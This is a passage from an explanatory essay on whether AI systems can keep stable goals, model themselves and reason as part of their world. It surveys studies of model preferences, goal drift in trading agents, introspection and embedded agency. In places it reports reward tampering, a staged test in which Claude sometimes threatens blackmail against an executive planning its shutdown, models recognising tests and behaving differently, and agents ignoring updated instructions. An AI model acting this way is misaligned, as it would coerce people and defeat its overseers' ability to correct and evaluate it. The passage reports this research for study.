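A system trained by reinforcement learning may end up pursuing the reward signal itself or something else that coincided with high reward during training. If it was trained with a tidiness rating, for example, its goal could be a high rating or clear floors. Its behaviour would look the same in either case until it had an opportunity to tamper with the rating.

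### Learning the goal along with the concepts

Jessica Taylor, who writes on AI alignment, argues that the difficulty of identifying ontologies is an obstacle to building capable AI as well as to aligning it with human intentions. A developer who cares only about performance still needs a system that can keep working towards its goal after learning something important. Her argument supports the case that general AI will take longer, because it makes a stable goal a requirement. Developers therefore also have a commercial reason to solve the problem.

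Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, agrees that a hand-written utility function would break. To write one that lasted, programmers would have to understand in advance how a far more advanced system will represent the world. He concludes that general AI will learn its utility function instead. People would show the system many rated examples of rooms, and it would connect the ratings to the concepts it already used to predict the world. As those concepts changed, further examples could correct the goal. Because the same kind of network would learn both the goal and the concepts, he expects the goal to work in new situations about as well as the concepts do. Such a goal could depend on internal features like those Claude uses in English, French and Chinese alike.

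Millidge's proposal does not provide the guarantee that de Blanc wanted. If an agent learns its goal from experience, later experience can change the goal in ways nobody intended. A learned utility function will also contain errors, and an agent that plans will tend to choose the plans whose value it overestimates. If it compares 1,000 plans that are each worth 5, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the plan that looks best will have an estimated value of about 8.2. The harm is greater if the agent's errors are largest for strange plans, because it will then favour strange plans, which may be much worse than ordinary ones.

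Taylor objects that learning a goal requires some way to check it. Anyone can tell whether a robot has washed the dishes without breaking them, but people's values are states of mind, and nobody has a list of correct answers to train on. This is a serious reason to doubt that a learned goal will match what people want, but a weaker reason to expect general AI to come late, because much of the work people do can be checked the way dishwashing can. A system might do that work very well and still have a goal that differs from the intended one in situations that training never covered.

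Anyone who argues that this problem will delay general AI also has to explain how people pursue goals as their picture of the world changes. People have no fixed utility function and change their minds about what they want, yet they build bridges and run hospitals. Somebody who learns that heat is molecular motion still wants a warm house. De Blanc recognised that people face ontological crises too, and suggested finding out how they reinterpret their values.

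The usual defence of utility functions is that an agent without one can lose money indefinitely, but this requires a trader who knows the agent's preferences and an agent that never notices the losses. Suppose somebody prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay 10p to swap a drink for one they prefer. Starting with juice, they pay for coffee, then tea, then juice again, and end up with the drink they started with and 30p less. Millidge adds that keeping preferences consistent takes a lot of computation. An agent that ranks 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs to compare and more than 20 million groups of three in which a cycle could occur.

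General AI may therefore need only goals that stay stable long enough for it to finish a piece of work and that it can sensibly revise, rather than a permanent utility function.

### How well language models' preferences fit together

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models already have something like a utility function. The researchers showed 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders. They then fitted a utility function that gives each outcome an average value and some random variation. For example, if two outcomes have averages of 2 and 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the function predicts that the model will choose the first about 84% of the time.

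A model that chose at random between each pair of outcomes would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three. The largest models produced cycles less than 1% of the time, and the fitted utility function was more accurate for larger models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

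Mazeika and colleagues also described to models futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were less willing to accept reversals of their strong preferences. This is the closest the study comes to testing goal stability, but the researchers caution that it does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

Averaging over both orders of the options can hide another kind of instability. A model that always picks the first option will look indifferent, although it is ignoring the content. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) argues that a choice that flips with the order or labels is a response to how the options are presented and doesn't express a preference.

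Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, make a broader criticism. Fitting a utility function to one set of choices is easy, so they tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from the 2025 study and had a language model write better and worse versions of each, giving seven versions ranked from worst to best. They checked these sets, kept 100, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent chooser should never pick a better version less often than a worse one. The table shows how often three sizes of GPT-5.4 met this standard.

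| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The standard is strict, because the researchers asked each question 20 times and one different answer can be enough to fail a whole ladder. If coherence came mainly from scale, the largest model should still have done best, but it did not. Reasoning helped all three models, which matters for agents because many of them reason before they act.

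*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made the choices more consequential by requiring 20 models to start on whichever task they chose. When the models chose between questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Excluding models that strongly favoured one position weakened the correlation to −0.60. For choices between professional tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. The link between capability and coherence therefore depends partly on what the models are choosing between.

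The remaining cycles may have some structure. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models which of two people a runaway car should hit. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers found more of these cycles than random errors around a single ranking could explain.

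Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several consistent rankings. Suppose it uses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time each. It will then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A two-thirds of the time each, although every individual ranking is consistent. A mixture of rankings often predicted models' choices better than a single ranking did, which they interpret as a sign that models hold plural preferences. But about three rankings were also needed to explain one model's answers (Qwen 2.5 14B) about which American cities have more people. Those questions have correct answers, so the same pattern can come from incomplete knowledge.

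A consistent ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings of outcomes for seven models. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models for essays, translations and other writing, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who could not see the promised outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

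When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better work. The models also responded to some consequences, since promising to fund something harmful made their work worse. But a ranking that predicts answers to a questionnaire may not function as a goal, so we can learn little from the coherence of such rankings about how steadily a system will pursue anything.

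### Whether agents keep the goals they are given

An AI agent usually gets its goal from a written instruction, so a more direct test is whether it still follows that instruction many steps later. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four language models manage a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that argued for the other goal without ordering it to switch.

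To measure drift, the researchers compared the percentage of its budget that an agent spent on suitable stocks with and without this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% was a drift of 0.2. When the instruction just said that the goal was profit, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Drift was much lower when the instruction added that profit was the agent's only goal.

In a harder version, agents had instructions to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying low-emission shares in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Its only lapse was not selling quite all of the old shares. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the goal after 16 steps.

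To find out why the agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the history of profit-seeking with filler text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was probably not the main cause. The agents seemed to be continuing the pattern of their earlier actions, though the researchers consider the evidence only suggestive.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the original pressure, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Several carried on in the same direction, sometimes while correctly stating the original goal. GPT-5.1 was the only model that resisted consistently across the trading tests.

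In a simulated emergency room, the same models recovered much better after taking over from a drifting agent. The simpler task or the models' own leanings about how to rank patients could explain the difference, so resistance in one setting doesn't reliably predict resistance in another. When Menon and colleagues changed the written instruction halfway through some trading runs, Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal. Following an established pattern can therefore make an agent abandon its goal or keep following one that its user has replaced.

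These results weaken the claim that trained systems cannot keep a goal, since a test that was hard for most 2024 models became easy for 2025 models. Long projects are harder because the agent may never face an obvious choice between two goals. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), drift builds up gradually from actions that each look reasonable. Developers have agents write plans and check their results, but a final check may find the mistake only after most of the work is done.

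*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two failures that a single drift score combines. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the text the agent is working from. In binding drift, the goal and the thing it concerns are both present, but the agent no longer connects them. For example, a robot might still have the instruction to protect the jigsaw and still see the pieces on the rug, yet sweep them up. Binding drift is closer to an ontological crisis, because the agent still has the words of the goal but has lost track of what they refer to.

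In the trading tests, the meaning of the goal stays fixed: a company's emissions are the same kind of thing at step 60 as at step 1. In real work, a goal's meaning can become unclear. Suppose an agent has to keep 100 valves of a certain type in stock, and the manufacturer replaces that type with two new ones that each fit half of the factory's machines. The agent could order 50 of each, order 100 of each, or ask what to do. As in the corridor, the original instruction fits more than one answer. Unlike de Blanc's agent, a language model can use what it knows about why factories keep spare parts, provided it notices that the instruction no longer fits. Researchers could test this by changing the parts list without pointing out the change and recording whether the machines keep running.

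## Can a network model itself?

A self-model is an agent's representation of itself. An agent can use it to recognise that its own concepts are out of date, which it has to do to notice that an instruction no longer fits. A self-model also helps an agent protect its ability to act. For example, a robot has to return to its charger before its battery runs out, and a software agent clearing disk space should not delete the program it runs on.

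An agent also needs a self-model to predict its own errors. Suppose an agent processes invoices, half of them typed and half handwritten. Each invoice it handles correctly saves £5, each mistake costs £50, and passing an invoice to a person saves nothing. The agent gets 98% of typed invoices right, so it gains an average of 0.98 × £5 − 0.02 × £50 = £3.90 on each. It gets only 80% of handwritten ones right and loses an average of £6 on each. If its self-model includes both accuracy rates, it will process the typed invoices and pass the handwritten ones to a person. If its self-model includes only its overall accuracy of 89%, it will predict an average loss of about £1 per invoice, and its best choice is to pass them all on.

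### Why training might leave no self-model

One argument against deep learning is based on the separation between training and use. A network in use has fixed weights and cannot inspect them, so according to this argument it gets too little feedback to develop a model of itself. The conclusion is that deep learning is unlikely to produce a general intelligence, which would need such a model to adapt itself to new tasks.

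The argument is right about the weights of most systems in use, but it leaves out other sources of feedback. When a transformer processes a word, it can use its own internal activity at earlier words as well as the words themselves. In a tool loop, it also receives the results of its actions. Reinforcement learning adds feedback on the model's own attempts, so a model that often makes a certain mistake can learn to check for it. Anything a system learns about itself during a job is still lost afterwards unless something stores it, which is part of the problem of continual learning.

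A related argument is that robust agency requires an agent to maintain a boundary between itself and its surroundings. A bacterium does this when it keeps its internal chemistry steady while the water around it changes. Animals and financial traders also face opponents who try to mislead them, and they don't have the resources to think about everything. An agent whose thinking uses up its own resources has a way to decide what is worth thinking about. And if an agent keeps changing as it learns, something in it has to stay fixed for it to remain a single agent.

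This resembles Jaeger's argument about cells that make themselves, but it is easier to test because it concerns what the boundary does. AI agents already face a version of the problem when a web page contains instructions to abandon their task. They have to treat those instructions as part of their surroundings instead of as orders. The trading agents that took over from GPT-4o mini often failed in a similar way by continuing another agent's behaviour as if it were their own.

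People and ordinary software can do part of this work. The software around the model can label who wrote each piece of text, and engineers supply the electricity and repairs. An AI agent may therefore need to represent the boundary between itself and its surroundings, but not to build and maintain its own body.

### Knowing facts about oneself

A model that correctly states that it is GPT-4o, made by OpenAI, probably learned this from its training data or its prompt. The fact may be useful to the model, but the model can state it without examining itself, just as a person can read their blood group from a card without testing their blood.

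Habits that a model acquires in training are a better test. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a study in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to make risky choices, such as picking the riskier of two lotteries. When asked how they approached such decisions, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. In the same study, models trained to write insecure code described their code as insecure.

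*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) suggests a simpler explanation. Ordinary text may already link insecure code with statements about writing it, so training a model to produce one makes the other more likely.

That explanation fits less well with a later experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Lindsey also describes. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different features. A model might learn, for example, to give a flat's size three times as much weight as its noise level. The models could report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training made the reports more accurate. The models could not have learned these weights from ordinary text, because the weights were random.

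An agent can use such knowledge wherever it came from. But the researchers had deliberately trained the models to have consistent habits, which are probably easier to describe than an accidental weakness such as misreading handwriting. Research on whether models know what they know is closer to the invoice problem. According to Lindsey, earlier studies found that when a question has a suitable format, the probabilities large models give their answers match reasonably well how often those answers are right. Training can also teach a model to predict whether it knows an answer.

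### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on that behaviour can. A prompt might give a list of animals to continue and ask for the second letter of the animal the model would name. If it would name a bear, the correct reply is "e". They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and trained a second model on the same examples. Both then predicted the first model's behaviour on new sets of prompts, without writing out any reasoning.

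| Model making the prediction | Accuracy in predicting Llama 70B | Accuracy in predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behavior better than the other model did, even though GPT-4o was generally more capable. More examples would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

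Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o to answer more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it to predict its new answers. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is evidence that the model was not just repeating a memorised description of itself.

Song and colleagues object that the outsider may do worse simply because it is a different kind of model. They therefore compared 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random initial weights. A model with special access to itself should predict its own preferences better than it predicts those of a nearly identical model.

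The researchers measured a model's preference between two sentences directly, using the probabilities it gave them. If a model gives "The cats sleep" ten times the probability of "The cats sleeps", its direct preference for the correct sentence is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. They also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. Across many pairs of sentences, a model's answers correlated only weakly with its own probabilities (0.25 at most). After the researchers accounted for similarity between models, a model had no advantage in predicting its own preferences. A test on choosing the next word gave the same result.

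The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Before special training, the models in Binder and colleagues' 2024 study predicted their own behavior about as poorly as if they had always guessed the most common answer, and Song and colleagues gave their models no such training. So training can seemingly teach models to predict themselves, at least for very short answers. Binder and colleagues did not compare a model with a nearly identical one, so it remains unclear whether their models had special access to themselves, but an agent can use an accurate prediction equally well with or without such access.

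The low accuracy matters more for an agent. Even after training, these models were right only about half the time on short answers, and they could not predict how long a response would be, the sentiment of a film review they would write, or what they would name a story's main character. They also had no special insight into whether they would give way under pressure. When asked whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would make it change its answer, Llama was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama, was right 76.5% of the time.

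Developers can get around this weakness by running the same weights on sample tasks and counting the mistakes, which isn't possible with people. If a copy of the agent gets 80 out of 100 handwritten invoices right, its true accuracy is probably between 72% and 88%. The agent needs about 91% to break even, so it should pass these invoices on.

A trial run also avoids some of the logical difficulties that arise when an agent reasons about itself. But it works only if the sample resembles the real job, and an agent can't rehearse an action on a real factory if the effects are permanent.

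### Reporting a change inside the network

Trial runs show what a system does but little about what happens inside it. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, therefore altered Claude models' internal activity and asked them to report the change. To find a pattern for "bread", for example, he recorded a model's activity when it was asked about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an inserted thought.

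A response counted as a success only if the model reported the insertion before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best setting. In 100 trials with no insertion, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one. Lindsey also checked whether the inserted patterns made the model more likely to answer yes in general. He inserted them during unrelated questions that the model normally answered with no, and it did not say yes more often.

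The question specified what the model should look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the inserted concept. This is a serious limitation for an agent, because usually nobody will warn it that one of its concepts has gone wrong.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes part of the mechanism in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. Some internal features respond to an inserted pattern and suppress other features that would otherwise produce the default answer, "no". Largely separate mechanisms then name the concept that the pattern represents.

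Before its later training, Gemma could not tell when a concept had been inserted. It reported an insertion in 42.3% of trials without one and about as often in trials with one. In another model, OLMo, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Macar and colleagues also trained one small adjustment to Gemma that raised detection of concepts outside the training set by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms. The ability may therefore be weak mainly because ordinary training rarely rewards its use.

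A simpler task shows why a correct report can prove less than it seems to. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo nine sentences, disturbed its internal activity during one of them and asked it which one. They also trained a simple probe to identify the sentence.

| Stage of training | Probe's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
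| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Even before training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. The disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model can report it without having general access to its own workings. Similarly, a person can notice being bumped into and still be wrong about why they chose their career. The result also depended heavily on the set-up. When Rubin and colleagues introduced the disturbance six layers later, the finished model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

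### What models can report about their reasoning

Inserted patterns are artificial, so it also matters whether models can report the concepts they use in ordinary work. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) identifies such concepts by their effect on what a model might say later. Suppose that slightly strengthening an internal pattern raises the score of the word "lightning" by 0.9 in one text, 0.1 in another and 0.2 in a third, an average of 0.4. The paper's method, the Jacobian lens, averages such effects over 1,000 texts to find a pattern for each word in the model's vocabulary.

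In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was strong just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

The method looks for patterns that affect words, so some success was inevitable. In a stricter test, researchers split the model's full internal pattern for a concept into two parts. The part made up of word patterns accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the full pattern. Swapping that part still put the new word in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for an equally strong change to the rest of the pattern.

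The same word patterns also affect reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a model asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" appeared inside the model although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Removing the most active word patterns throughout a text left the model fluent, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

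A model's report can therefore reveal a concept it is using, but much of its activity is inaccessible to such reports. When the researchers replaced the model's concept of "Spanish" with "French" as it read a Spanish passage, it reported that the passage was in French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An agent could similarly describe a skill incorrectly while performing it well, or fail to find the cause of a mistake it made automatically.

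### Using self-knowledge to act

Another experiment by Lindsey came closer to testing the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. He forced an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into Claude's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When he inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before the forced word, it more often said it had meant the word and invented a reason for it. Inserting the pattern afterwards didn't have a similar effect.

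The model was apparently checking its earlier internal activity to decide which words were its own. An agent could use this ability to reject text that someone else put into its history. But the experiment also shows that a false internal record can mislead the model, and that its explanation may be made up.

A model's knowledge of its situation can also affect its decisions. In a staged scenario described by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional" appeared before the model had written anything, and it never threatened blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, it sometimes made the threat. This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test, though suppressing the concept of fiction may have had other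 effects too. Models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run.

These findings refute the claim that deep learning leaves no room for a self-model. Models can often describe habits researchers have trained into them, and some of what they represent about themselves and their situation affects their behavior. They are much less reliable at predicting their own longer answers or noticing an internal change without a hint, and an agent on a long project needs both abilities. The experiments on habits, self-prediction and inserted concepts all used short tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent can use self-knowledge to pursue a goal for weeks. Developers can use trial runs and outside checks to partly make up for a poor self-model when errors are routine,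 but these help less when an agent's concepts stop fitting the world in a way nobody thought to test.

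## Can an AI system reason as a part of the world it acts on?

An agent that represents itself also has to reason about a world that contains it. The standard theory of ideal agents omits this situation. The theory's best-known example is AIXI, a reward-maximising agent that Hutter proposed in 2000 for any environment a computer can simulate.

### An agent outside its world

AIXI works in steps. At each step it sends out an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r. At step k, with m as the last step, it chooses its action by this formula:

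aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- Each q is a program that represents one possible environment, and U is a universal computer, which can run any program. The last sum includes only those programs that turn the actions a₁ to aₘ into exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ.
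- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits. The weight 2^(−ℓ(q)) halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for more.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the last step.
- Each Σ over o and r adds up the possible responses of the environment, and each max picks the best action given what has arrived by then. The arg max at the front returns the action itself instead of its value.

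Suppose only one step remains and two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter program has eight times the weight. It predicts a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, while the longer program predicts 0 for left and 5 for right. Left scores 8 × 1 = 8 and right scores 1 × 5 = 5, so AIXI goes left. If an earlier observation had contradicted the 10-bit program, the sum would exclude it and AIXI would go right.

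No computer can carry out this calculation exactly. The last sum covers every possible program, including some that run for ever, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all the ones that do. AIXI is also far larger than the world it models, since it contains a complete model of every computable world and all its consequences. A household robot, by contrast, is smaller than the living room it has to model. If it has 1,000 bits of memory, a complete record of that memory would fill it and leave no space for the rest of the room.

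AIXI's hypotheses also leave out AIXI itself. Each program q takes AIXI's actions as input, so no q describes the machine that chooses them. No q could, because every q is computable and AIXI is not. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and compare it to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. Nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. A robot that planned this way would assume it could still choose its actions after drilling through its own processor.

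### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys what a theory of agents that are part of their world would have to explain. It divides the subject into four overlapping problems: how an agent can choose an action when it might predict that action, how it can model a world larger than itself, how it can trust a changed version of itself, and how it can keep its own parts working toward one goal.

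Choosing becomes difficult as soon as an agent can work out what it will do. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. It knows its own program and the program of its world:

```
Agent
A1  For a limited time, look for a proof of a sentence of the form
    "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y".
A2  If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, take the 5.
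A3  Otherwise, take the 10.
```

World
W1  If the agent takes the 10, pay 10.
W2  If the agent takes the 5, pay 5.
```

Given enough time, the agent always takes the $5, although one would expect the search to find nothing of the kind and the agent to take the $10 on line A3. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof short enough for the agent to find.
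2. The search on line A1 finds it. Since 5 is greater than 0, line A2 makes the agent take the $5.
3. Line W2 pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10. In standard logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true too.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own proof system can follow steps 1 to 4 and prove this.
6. Löb's theorem states that a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. So P has a proof.
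7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if this sentence is provable, it is true" only for sentences it can already prove. This is surprising because one might expect a reliable system to be able to prove that whatever it proves is true. The agent makes no logical mistake. It refuses the $10 because it has proved that taking it would bring nothing, and the proof works only because it refuses.

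This problem depends partly on the agent's design. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for short proofs first and takes whichever note looks better. It takes the $10, because the true values of both notes are very easy to prove. But if the world's program is harder to follow, the misleading proof may be shorter, and the agent would then choose the wrong note again.

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a similar difficulty. To value the $10 note, it divides the probability of taking it and being richer by the probability of taking it. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, it has to divide zero by zero.

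A little uncertainty makes the division possible, but the answer can still be unreasonable. Suppose a robot always takes the left-hand path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will expect a right turn to end badly, because a damaged robot has many other problems. This resembles the mistake with the hospital records, since the damage would cause both the turn and the bad ending.

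Developers can instead make the agent try each action occasionally, at times it can't predict. This works in many cases, but it can mislead an agent when others respond to its character. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a security guard whose employer can read the guard's intentions. The employer may forgive a single random theft but won't hire a guard who steals as a policy. A guard who learned only from random thefts might wrongly conclude that a policy of stealing is profitable.

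### Modelling a world that contains the modeller

Bayesian learning starts with a list of possible worlds and shifts weight towards those that predict well. It usually assumes that the true world is on the list. An agent smaller than its world can't meet this condition in any straightforward way.

An agent that is part of the world can still predict well. If it gives a 100-bit program a starting weight of 2^−100, its total loss over its lifetime will exceed that program's by at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69, measured by the loss used to train language models. This limit holds even if every program the agent considers is false.

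Its beliefs about why things happen have no such protection. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 60% of the time or that it lands tails 60% of the time, and the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The agent will therefore favour the first hypothesis by about 58 to 1 when heads are ahead by ten, and the second by the same odds when tails are ahead by ten. It will swing between the two forever.

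An agent that includes itself in its model of the world faces another difficulty, a logical one. Demski and Garrabrant imagine somebody drawing a map of an unfinished road for builders who will look at the map and then build something different, so no map can be right. Two rock-paper-scissors players who could predict each other perfectly would face the same problem, which game theory resolves by having each play every move a third of the time. But game theory assumes the players know each other's strategies, whereas an agent in the world has to learn what others will do. If each agent simulates the other, including the other's simulation of it, neither finishes.

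Reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed in 2015, prevent this loop. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle, and it answers at random when a definite answer would produce a contradiction. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then does the opposite of the oracle's answer. "Yes" makes the machine output 0 and "no" makes it output 1, so a fixed answer is always wrong. If the oracle chooses its answer by tossing a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is false.

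With such an oracle, an AIXI-like agent can consider worlds that contain other agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach deserves more attention, partly because a program can approximate such an oracle ever more closely, although it can't compute how close it is. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, which they consider a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

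Assuming unlimited computing power also ignores that real agents don't know everything their beliefs imply. A person can know the definition of π without knowing its billionth digit. The usual test of an agent's probabilities is that nobody can use them to construct a set of bets that is sure to make money from the agent, but passing it requires knowing every logical consequence of the agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks claim A is 50% likely and claim B 30% likely, and hasn't noticed that A implies B. A trader who has noticed sells the agent a ticket that pays £1 if A is true, for 50p, and buys from the agent a ticket that pays £1 if B is true, for 30p. The trader keeps at least 20p, because whenever the ticket on A pays out, the ticket on B does too.

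Logical induction, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Taylor and two others introduced in 2016, relaxes the test. It considers only bets that somebody could find by fairly quick computation, so an agent can pass and still be wrong about a claim whose proof is very long. An agent with limited knowledge can therefore meet this standard for reasoning about mathematics. Demski and Garrabrant present it as an early attempt. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, an instalment of the same work, points out that the method may run more slowly than the strategies it competes with. Logical induction also supplies beliefs but does not settle how an agent should choose, so an agent that is sure it will take the $5 may still have poor beliefs about taking the $10.

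### Agents that predict themselves

A simpler way to put AIXI into its world is to have it predict its own actions and observations as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI and prove that its predictions can fail even in an almost trivial world, where each observation repeats the agent's last action. The proof requires an adversary to choose the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. A standard adjustment that makes the probabilities sum to 1 also removes the failure in worlds without chance. The result therefore shows a flaw in the predictor, but it doesn't establish that the agent would behave badly.

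*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further. Hutter is a co-author, and most of the team works at Google. The agents in the paper weigh hypotheses about whole universes, each containing the agent as well as its surroundings. The paper proves that a predictor can exist whose hypotheses include programs that consult the predictor itself. If an agent gives the true universe some weight from the start, its predictions converge on the truth, even when that universe contains other agents that are learning about that agent.

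One of their conditions is that the agent gives every action a nonzero probability, which avoids the division by zero. This is easy to arrange, for example by including a universe in which everything happens at random. But it doesn't ensure that the agent has reasonable expectations about actions it hardly ever takes, as the example of the robot and the cosmic ray shows.

These agents can cooperate where standard ones would not. Suppose two copies of a program play a game in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its own choice as separate from the world defects, because defecting scores more whatever the other does. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. If the other player makes the same choice only with probability p, the expected score is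 3p for cooperating and 5 − 4p for defecting, so cooperating is better when p is above about 71%.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent that prefers simple explanations, in the sense of short programs, will tend to expect similar agents to behave alike. Suppose two agents each take 1,000 bits to describe, but describing both takes only 1,100 because they share most of their code. The 900 bits saved give a universe containing both agents about 2^900 times the weight it would have if they were unrelated. This could matter in practice because developers run many copies of one model.

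But treating one's own action as evidence is controversial. A doctor who carelessly applied this rule to the hospital records would withhold a treatment that works. Meulemans and colleagues chose the rule partly because current AI models estimate which events usually follow others, and don't easily represent what an intervention would do.

They see a practical counterpart to their predictor in a transformer trained on records of agents that predict one another. The transformer answers without simulating the other agents simulating it, so it never enters an endless loop. This is a good reason to think self-reference is not a logical barrier for trained networks. Their predictions may still be inaccurate. In the experiments on self-prediction, models were right about their own short answers only about half the time.

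### Trusting a later self and one's own parts

A long plan depends on what the agent will do later, when it knows more. Somebody driving to a new city plans the route but trusts their future self to handle each turn of the wheel. An agent that rewrites its own program, or builds a better one, needs the same trust in something it can't fully predict.

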